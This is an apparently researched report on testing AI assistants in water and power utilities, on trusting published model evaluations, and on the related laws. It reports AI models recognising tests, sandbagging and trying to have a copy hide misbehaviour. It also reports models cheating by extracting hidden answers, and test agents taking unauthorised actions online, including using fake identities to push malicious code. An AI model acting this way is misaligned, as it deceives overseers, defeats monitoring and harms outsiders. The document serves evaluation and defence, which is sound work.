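Suppose 20 water companies install assistants that all use the same model. Each company tests its own assistant and finds a 1% chance per year that it will give dangerous advice. Across the 20 companies, that is an average of one failure every five years. The chance that all 20 assistants fail in the same year is practically zero if the failures are independent, but 1% if every failure comes from a fault in the shared model.

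This is a common-mode failure. The companies can't detect the danger by testing separately, because each test measures only how often one assistant fails. Each company would find the same 1% failure rate whether or not the assistants fail together.

Even a small share of common faults makes it much more likely that two companies' assistants will fail together. Suppose two neighbouring companies plan to lend each other staff and water in an emergency, and each company's assistant has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the assistants fail independently, the chance of both failing in a year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each company's failures come from a fault that hits both at once, the chance rises to about 1 in 900, and the neighbour's help is about 11 times as likely to be unavailable when the company needs it.

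Such a failure could come from a faulty update, an outage at the developer, or a government order to suspend access, like the one Anthropic received in 2026. Thapa and colleagues point out that tampering anywhere in the AI supply chain, including data sources and software libraries, can expose otherwise unconnected organisations. Maps of pipes and cables don't show these links. Operators may not know that they share a model, because different vendors can build it into their products.

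AI also depends on the services it helps to run. Pendleton and colleagues note that it needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. If an electricity company relied on a remote model to recover from a blackout, the blackout might cut off its access to the model. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace human workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in.

The Carnegie paper urges US federal and state governments and businesses to manage the risks of AI in infrastructure now, using established practices for new technology. Pendleton and colleagues argue that the current rush to build AI has enough momentum to absorb the cost of resilience measures, and that later changes could be prohibitively expensive. This is a good argument for equipment that may stay in service for 15 years, because a company that builds a treatment works without manual controls can't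 cheaply add them after it discovers a problem with the model. The argument is weaker for ordinary software, which the company can replace in a few years, and detailed rules written for today's models might soon be out of date.

A second model from another developer would protect an operator against one developer's outage. It would protect less reliably against wrong answers, since developers train their models on much of the same material, and it would double the testing. A procedure that needs no AI is a better safeguard if staff practise it. A regulator or trade association could keep a list of which operators in the sector depend on which models, then run an exercise in which one model fails everywhere at once. The exercise might show, for example, that every company's fallback plan relies on the same contractor.

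### AI use that the company hasn't approved

A company can test only the AI it knows about. Between December 2025 and April 2026, researchers at Australia's CSIRO interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 communications, energy and water organisations. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at all but one of the organisations were using AI without approval. Some interviewees estimated that 80 or 90% of staff did so.

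The users included administrators with special access to the company's systems. Most use was interactive, with a person reading the output. The researchers found no sign of agents or safety-critical uses, and they observed no major incidents. This is only partly reassuring, because the interviewees were describing use that staff don't tell them about. If a technician used his own phone to ask a chatbot about a pump fault, the question wouldn't appear in any log, even if the answer affected the repair.

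The one organisation that reported no unapproved use credited early and comprehensive blocking. But blocking can't cover personal phones, and at other organisations unapproved use continued after approved tools became available. A company would probably learn more by asking staff what they use, promising not to punish them, and testing the most common uses first. If engineers already ask a chatbot to interpret alarm codes, the company can test how often the chatbot misinterprets codes from the company's own equipment.

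Operators can also acquire unapproved AI through the products they buy. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that these products may contain AI features the organisation has never checked for. CISA and its partners advise operators to use their contracts to find out what AI a product contains, where the model runs and whether they can switch it off. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, writes that five separately prepared sector reviews all found AI adoption outpacing governance, even at the most capable organisations. A small utility that thinks it has no AI to test should therefore check whether that is true.

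### An acceptance test for a control-room assistant

Suppose the invented water company wants an assistant that reads alarms, sensor histories and procedures, and advises the controller on duty, but can't send commands to the plant. The company records the exact version of the model, its instructions and the software it connects to, then tests the assistant in four stages. The stages follow the order CISA and its partners recommend, from equipment set aside for testing, through realistic systems, to the live plant.

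1. Recorded and simulated cases. The assistant responds to 300 routine alarms from the company's records and 60 emergencies that engineers have built in a simulator. A program carries out each recommendation in the simulator and records what happens to the water. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, use a similar method for power grids, in which an evaluator hidden from the agent recalculates the physical result.

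2. Spoiled inputs. Engineers delete some sensor readings, replace others with old ones, and hide instructions in suppliers' notices. The assistant should report the gaps and ignore the instructions. If it obeys even one hidden instruction, the company sends it back to the vendor.

3. Staff trials. Controllers from every shift handle simulated emergencies, some without the assistant, some with correct advice from it and some with wrong advice that the testers have planted. The testers time the answers and switch the assistant off partway through some sessions.

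4. Live data, hidden advice. For three months the assistant receives live data from the plant, but controllers don't see its advice. Engineers compare the advice with what staff did and with what happened.

The company has to combine the assistant's accuracy with the behaviour of its staff. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the assistant is right. Staff working alone succeed in a share *s* of cases, with right advice they succeed in a share *r*, and with wrong advice in a share *w*. With the assistant, they succeed in *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w* of cases. The assistant therefore helps only if:

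*a* > (*s* − *w*) ÷ (*r* − *w*)

Suppose the first and third stages give these results:

| | Routine alarms | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Staff succeed alone | 97% | 80% |
| Staff succeed with right advice | 99% | 95% |
| Staff succeed with wrong advice | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy the assistant needs in order to help | 89% | 67% |
| Accuracy in the test | 294 of 300 (98%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Staff succeed with the assistant | 98.6% | 77% |

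The assistant is useful for routine alarms. In emergencies it is right more often than not, but controllers perform slightly worse with it because they follow it too readily when it is wrong.

The company could ask the vendor for a better model or train its controllers. Suppose practice in spotting bad advice raises the controllers' success rate in emergencies where the assistant is wrong from 50% to 70%. The accuracy the assistant needs in order to help them then falls from 67% to 40%. With the same assistant as before, controllers now succeed 85% of the time, which is better than they do alone.

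These figures are less certain than they look. If the 70% came from 28 successes in 40 sessions, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 55% to 82%. If the true rate were 55%, the assistant would need to be right 63% of the time, slightly more than it was in the test. The planted mistakes may also be too easy to spot. A real assistant probably makes most of its mistakes in the most confusing emergencies, where controllers struggle too. Testers should therefore plant mistakes that the assistant made in the first stage.

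The company could reasonably accept the assistant for routine alarms and keep it out of emergencies until more staff have taken part in the trials. It would then need a rule for telling the two apart, because a serious incident can begin with an ordinary alarm. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. A simple program could blank the assistant's screen if more than 20 alarms arrive in ten minutes, or if a reading goes outside the range covered in the tests. Controllers would practise that changeover, including at night.

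When the vendor changes the model, the company can repeat the first two stages overnight, since a computer runs and marks them. It needs to repeat the staff trials only if the assistant starts making different kinds of mistake. The contract should require the vendor to announce model changes in advance, because otherwise the controllers may be the first to notice them.

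## How far operators can rely on the tests

The water company designed the tests of its own assistant, so it knew what they covered. It has to rely on other people's tests for information about attackers' abilities and for much of what it knows about how models behave. Those results can mislead the company even if the testers scored every run correctly.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell that it is in a behaviour test, it may behave well only during the test. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, acknowledges that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention this. Compared with its predecessor, the model less often said that it suspected a test, so a tester who counted only those remarks would have thought the problem was shrinking. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo Research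 cited the model's ability to recognise tests as a reason it could not properly assess the model.

Similar doubts arose in June about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) observed the model reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had caught these faults, but said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

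This makes a falling count of faults hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding simulation, which suggests that it probably behaves better, but operators can't rule out from the count alone that it hides its faults better.

Recognition also weakens the 3/*n* limit on the error rate after *n* error-free trials. If the model recognises a share *q* of the trials and behaves perfectly in those, only the rest are informative, and the limit becomes:

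3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *q*))

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 clean trials, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Nobody knows *q* for a given model, so an operator can't simply correct for it.

When a model passes a capability test, it matters much less whether it recognized the test. GPT-6.2 Astra needed the skill to solve Zero Energy whether or not it knew that the company was fictional. A failed test is less reliable because the model might have failed on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Forkast describes one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, in which a model tried to game the evaluation but completely misjudged what the test was measuring in about 70% of the samples. Such attempts are still clumsy, but better models will probably guess right more often.

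Testers are trying to make their scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company extended its tests of the model to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Testers can also directly measure whether models recognise a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) place models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they sabotage safety research, and examine whether the models can tell such scenarios from real deployment. The second measurement helps a reader judge how far to trust a test that finds no problems.

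An operator can test the assistant in more realistic conditions than the developer can. During the water company's three-month trial on live data, the assistant does the same work with the same inputs as it would after approval, so it has few clues that it is being tested. The trial can't show what the assistant would do if it controlled a pump, but it provides better evidence about the assistant's advice than a simulation would.

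### When the released product has changed

When a test uses an early version of a model, the operator has to ask how far the released model differs. The second checkpoint of Mythos Preview, for example, was stronger than the first. METR published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but it had made the observations 47 days earlier, on a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. Early testing does give the developer time to act on the results, and OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, which removes most of the doubt about whether the results apply to the released model.

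A developer can also change the product without changing the model. Claude Opus 5.5 went on sale with a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to defeat its cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic was working to reduce the number of harmless requests that the safeguards blocked. If it narrows the margin, the same model may help with requests that it refused in September. This would help defenders and might also help some attackers.

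Some of Anthropic's results may instead overstate how often customers will see harmful responses, because the company tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

Better tools around a model can also increase its abilities. An attacker may have a better scaffold than the testers used, and an operator may connect its own assistant to a maintenance system that no test included.

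New models can also make a risk assessment outdated. METR reported on four Anthropic models in the five months to 9 November. One of them, Opus 5.5, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card, three weeks after METR's report on Mythos 5.1. An operator that reviews its assumptions once a year would miss several such advances.

METR has tried assessing companies at intervals instead of only when they release a model. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers one month in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. That exercise concerned AI agents working inside those companies, so an operator still needs its own list of events that should prompt a new assessment.

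| Event | What the operator should reassess |
|---|---|
| A developer or vendor changes the model, even under the same name | The operator's own acceptance tests, and whether published results still apply |
| A developer changes its safeguards or opens a restricted model to more users | How easily attackers can get the model's help |
| Someone publishes or steals a model's weights | Any allowance for the developer's safeguards and monitoring |
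| A new model passes a test that earlier ones failed | The part of the attack path that the test informs |
| The operator gives its assistant new tools, data or permissions | The worst the assistant could now do, and the whole chain of connected software |
| A tester corrects a result or finds that the model cheated | Every estimate that used the result |
| A similar operator suffers an attack or an AI failure | Whether the same weakness exists here |
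| The operator changes its network, night staffing or manual fallback | How closely the test conditions match its own |

Most of these checks take an hour with the risk register and need no new test. The main exception is a change to a model the operator uses in its control room.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Outside testers work on terms that the developer has agreed to. In September, METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 on terms that are common for such reviews. It worked unpaid and had ten business days of access for its capability tests. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. For Mythos 5.1, METR lists information from Anthropic among its primary evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

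Developers could also block the publication of some findings. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information. METR changed no conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic could veto the review of its August risk report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but made no redactions.

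In the autumn, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Access | Six staff on site, with access to internal tools | A separate scope for each assessor |
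| Subject | Risk assessments, including how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Covert misbehaviour (Apollo), a large training run and monitoring (METR), OpenAI's own behaviour tests (Transluce), and the internal workings of models (Goodfire) |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information, and METR can disclose that it happened | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how it affected their conclusions |
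| Veto or delay | Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions | OpenAI can request a delay, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators more access, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that the company can't block METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can still redact the evidence for them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

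A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and might help other developers advance. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." A water company would have little chance of seeing evidence that was withheld from a parliamentary committee.

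OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can publicly report which access requests OpenAI declined. Its full, unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management.

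Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

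Critics think these limits matter. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this.

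Payment and personal ties can also affect independence. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

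METR's published work is some evidence against that view. In May, METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had since appeared. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. METR can evidently disagree with Anthropic in public, but it is still unknown whether it would keep its access after a finding that seriously damaged the company.

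### The auditors due by 31 December

Six companies have also promised to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe it in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments. The Accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies have since accepted:

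- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

No date is set for the auditors to finish, so an operator shouldn't postpone a decision to wait for an audit report. The new auditors may add less than the announcement suggests because, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four existing assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord.

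An operator can't renegotiate these terms, but it can give more weight to results that others have reproduced. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A test that several groups can repeat depends less on any one tester's relationship with the developer. The operator should also consider who benefits from a finding. A developer gains if its model seems safe but may also gain if the model seems powerful, so a striking claim of either kind needs a second source.

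### Tests that affect outsiders

On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. It had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent used fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code.

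AISI believes no real-world harm resulted. It had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the safeguards against cyber misuse, and the tasks were almost impossible to complete. The rate of one run in 12 is therefore a poor guide to how often a released product would do this. Some agents also found and used material that another agent had left online, so the ten runs were not independent.

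AISI could not tell to what extent the agents understood that their actions were real. A model that mistakes the real world for a test, which is the opposite of the recognition problem, may do things it would otherwise avoid. An operator that tests its assistant on simulated emergencies therefore has a further reason to keep safety limits outside the assistant's control.

AISI concluded that it and other evaluators should have to justify internet access for each test. It also concluded that they should monitor runs as they happen, block anything out of scope, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. The NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse added that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

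These controls may make some results less realistic. Real attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may perform worse than it would for an attacker. Testers can reduce this difference by supplying offline copies of common tools and documents, and they should report which restrictions they imposed.

In a more serious incident, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. NPR reports that after details of the attack emerged, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

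METR's *Updates* has since reported that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the internal monitoring OpenAI uses to catch such behaviour, and found a number of new weaknesses. OpenAI can fix these weaknesses, but they give operators another reason not to rely on a developer's monitoring.

An operator that commissions its own AI test needs the same precautions and has more at stake. The testbed should have no connection to the live plant, including through a supplier's maintenance link, and a person should watch each run and be able to stop it. The operator should also ask how the testers will store its network plans. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a testing company's files on a water works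 would be valuable to an attacker.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

Tests miss real abilities much more often than they record abilities that don't exist. Operators can therefore treat an ability shown in a test as strong evidence of danger, but a failed attempt gives them only weak evidence that the model is safe.

Suppose a security manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can take over a network like hers. If the model has the ability, the test reveals it 60% of the time. If it doesn't, the test still records a success 1% of the time, perhaps because of a scoring error. Bayes' rule gives her revised estimates:

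after a success: 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 98%

after a failure: 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 29%

The success makes it almost certain that the model can do the task, but the failure still leaves a substantial chance that it can. The table shows the same calculation for a more thorough test and for one that a model can easily cheat on.

| Test | Reveals a real ability | Records a false success | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure |
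|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 1% | 98% | 29% |
| Thorough | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Easy to cheat | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

Cheating is the main exception on the side of success. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon at 50% reliability depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs:

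| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Testers can address this by reading the logs and reporting cheating separately. An operator considering the model should read the findings on cheating too, because a model that cheats on a test may also take shortcuts on real tasks.

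Even when a model really succeeds in a test, the result can also overstate the danger to a particular operator if its network has defences that the test network lacked. The model does have the ability, but the same attack may not work against that operator.

A model's failures on a test are informative when the testers have tried hard to make it succeed, with many attempts, large budgets and skilled people adjusting the tools. Even specialists have difficulty finding a model's limits. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but could not establish one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. A convincing claim that a model lacks an ability usually needs several kinds of evidence.

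A failure is also strong evidence when a better model couldn't remove its cause. An undersized dosing pump will stop the next model too, but a model that ran out of tokens may succeed with a larger budget.

The same reasoning applies to faults in a model that the operator uses itself. An operator that finds one invented sensor reading knows the model can invent them, but a week without one is very weak evidence that it can't.

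### Questions to ask about a published result

1. Which checkpoint did the testers use, and when? Is it the version that attackers, or the operator's own staff, can use now?
2. Did the testers leave the safeguards on, and has the developer changed them since?
3. How many attempts did the model get, and with what budget and tools?
4. Did anyone read the logs for cheating, and how did it affect the score?
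5. If the result concerns behaviour, did the testers check whether the model recognised the test?
6. What defences did the target have, and does the operator have the same ones at night and at weekends?
7. Who paid for the test, who supplied the evidence, and who could edit, redact, delay or block the report?
8. Has an independent group obtained a similar result?
9. Which assumption in the operator's own assessment does the result change?

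Few reports will answer all nine questions. Missing answers matter most when a result seems to justify spending less on protection. A water company can disconnect an exposed pump controller based on an imperfect report, because the precaution does little harm if the report is wrong. But if the company doesn't know a test's budget, scoring or model version, it shouldn't remove a safeguard because the model failed that test.

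## Laws and regulators that can require operators to act

In many sectors, the law requires operators to manage their cyber risks, and a regulator can ask how they have done it. None of the laws in the table explicitly requires operators to respond to AI model tests. But a test finding can still create a duty under a law that requires protection in proportion to the risk, because it may show that the risk has grown. If a law prescribes fixed steps instead, a finding does not change the operator's duties until the rule is rewritten.

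| Law or regime | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 directive | Mostly medium-sized and large operators, in 18 sectors | National authorities | National laws were due by October 2024, and many countries were late |
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial companies, and their critical technology suppliers | Financial supervisors | Applies since January 2025 |
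| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and users of AI in certain roles, including infrastructure safety | Mainly national authorities | Lawmakers agreed to postpone the start from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| UK: NIS Regulations 2018 | Larger operators in energy, transport, water, health and digital services | Sector regulators | In force |
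| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The same operators, plus data centres, managed service providers and key suppliers | Sector regulators | Still before Parliament |
| UK: critical third parties regime | Suppliers to finance that the Treasury designates | Financial regulators | Rules in force since January 2025 |
| US: grid reliability standards | Companies that own or run the high-voltage grid | The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and the federal energy regulator, FERC | In force |
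| US: bank supervision | Banks and some of their suppliers | The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators | In force |
| US: America's Water Infrastructure Act 2018 | Community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | In force |

### Operators' duties to manage cyber risk

NIS2 and the UK's older NIS Regulations both require operators to take measures that are appropriate and proportionate to their risks, taking account of the state of the art. NIS2 also requires the board to approve and oversee those measures. The maximum fine in the UK is £17 million. In the EU, the maximum for the most important operators is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

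Suppose an electricity company's 2025 assessment assumes that very few attackers could take over a well-run office network. The company would struggle to defend that assumption to its regulator after the Zero Energy result, particularly as the NCSC has said that assessments of that age are likely to be out of date. But neither law specifies what the company should do next. If it reviews the assumption, decides that its other barriers are strong enough and records why, it may well have complied.

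DORA comes closest to requiring operators to use model tests. It requires financial companies to gather information on cyber threats, analyse the likely effect on their resilience, and review their risk scenarios at least once a year. Published AISI results are information of this kind, so a bank that never looked at any would struggle to show that it complies.

The US grid standards require a grid company to check for new security patches for its more important systems at least every 35 days. The company then has 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk without it. It can therefore take up to 70 days and still comply, even if a new model has shown that attackers can exploit the flaw in hours. To change the interval, NERC would have to draft a new standard and FERC would have to approve it, which usually takes years. NERC can act faster by issuing an alert.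 Companies must report how they responded to its more serious alerts, but they don't have to follow the advice.

US banks have a more flexible duty to adjust their security programmes as technology and threats change. Water utilities have the weakest rules. The 2018 act requires them to assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, and to certify to the EPA every five years that they have done so. In 2023 the EPA tried to go further by having states check cyber security during routine inspections of waterworks. Three states and two industry associations sued, a court suspended the policy, and the EPA withdrew it within eight months of issuing it.

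The UK's new Bill would tighten some of these duties. Operators would have to report an incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would also have to report significant intrusions that had not yet disrupted a service. This might cover cases like the Monterrey intrusion, in which the attacker never reached the plant. As introduced, the Bill would also let ministers order an operator to take specific steps when national security is at risk, which would be the most direct way for a test finding to lead to a binding order.

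The House of Lords is due to consider the Bill again on 7 December. The Bill's main duties need further regulations, and Compliance Hub (2026) does not expect those duties to take effect until around 2028. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. The amendment's details will also come later, after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

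### Duties that reach suppliers

An operator can't patch a product that its supplier hasn't fixed, so some laws reach the supplier as well. DORA, for example, specifies terms that banks must put in their contracts with technology vendors, as the law firm Linklaters notes. It also puts the most important vendors under direct oversight by the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and financial markets. The ESAs' first list of these vendors, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

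A test finding has already affected this oversight. According to the ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), the authorities asked relevant suppliers how they were handling frontier models and used the answers to set priorities for 2027. They are also adding AI risks to their method for examining suppliers. This could help address the risk that many banks fail together because they share a model, since a supervisor of the cloud company can see links that no single bank can.

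The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties, but it binds a supplier only after the Treasury has designated it. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, said the regime still had to be made operational. It also noted that the Bank of England expects other important suppliers to be resilient even if the Treasury has not designated them. In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, can examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks, as the OCC (2026) explains in its cyber security report.

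Operators outside finance mostly depend on their contracts. The UK Bill would require managed service providers, data centres and digital services to tell affected customers about a significant incident, so a water company would learn if its IT contractor had been attacked. The government has also suggested banning essential services from buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products sold in the EU, including many plant controllers, to design them securely and handle vulnerabilities. The Act covers new products, so it will do less for a controller that a treatment works installed in 2015.

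### Duties when an operator uses AI

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The act's preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example. It excludes components used only for cyber security, so a tool that scans a water company's network for flaws would not count, even if it used a frontier model. A separate high-risk category, which applies to banks, covers systems that judge whether people are creditworthy but exempts those that detect fraud.

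The operator's duties will be fairly light. It must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The maker has heavier duties, including risk management and testing for accuracy. An operator that builds its own high-risk assistant from a frontier model counts as the maker and takes on these duties.

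Under one of these duties, a test finding could oblige an operator to stop using a system. If an operator has reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk to health or safety even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. Suppose that in 2028 a tester reports that a widely used model often invents missing sensor readings, and a water company's pressure monitor runs on that model. The company would have to check whether its monitor did the same and, if so, switch it off. Until December 2027, the company can treat such a report as advice, unless its general cyber or safety duties already cover the problem.

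Neither the UK nor the US has an equivalent law for AI in infrastructure. According to the OCC, US bank regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative models and agents.

### Duties on model developers

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, with stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents to the Commission. A test that reveals a dangerous ability can therefore oblige the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

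Operators get little of this information directly. The developer must give documentation to companies that build its model into their own AI systems, so the vendor of a control-room assistant can learn about the model's abilities and limits. A water company that only buys the assistant has to ask the vendor. A company that uses no AI but wants to know what attackers could do has no right to any of this information. Under a voluntary code that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, developers report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the authorities within two days, but the code does not require them to warn other operators.

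The UK has no comparable statute, and AISI tests models by agreement. The US federal government relies on the voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, but California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The Congressional Research Service cites a bill in Congress that would require pre-deployment evaluation of certain models, and a draft bill that covers security testing.

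### What financial regulators did after Mythos Preview

Financial regulators reacted to Claude Mythos Preview within weeks, almost entirely under existing laws. In April 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of large banks to warn them about such models (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*, 2026). The governor of the Bank of England said the same month that he saw major cyber security risks from Mythos (Insurance Journal, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

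On 15 May the Bank, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement. The FCA's version asks boards to understand the risk, and firms to repair flaws faster and at scale, manage the open-source software they depend on, and recover quickly from disruption. A footnote says the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations", but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reads it, probably correctly, as a clear signal of how the FCA will expect firms to apply the existing rules. Those rules require UK financial firms to be able to keep their important services running through "severe but plausible" disruption. The FCA has publicly warned that misuse of these models would amplify cyber threats, so it may expect firms to count an AI-driven attack as plausible.

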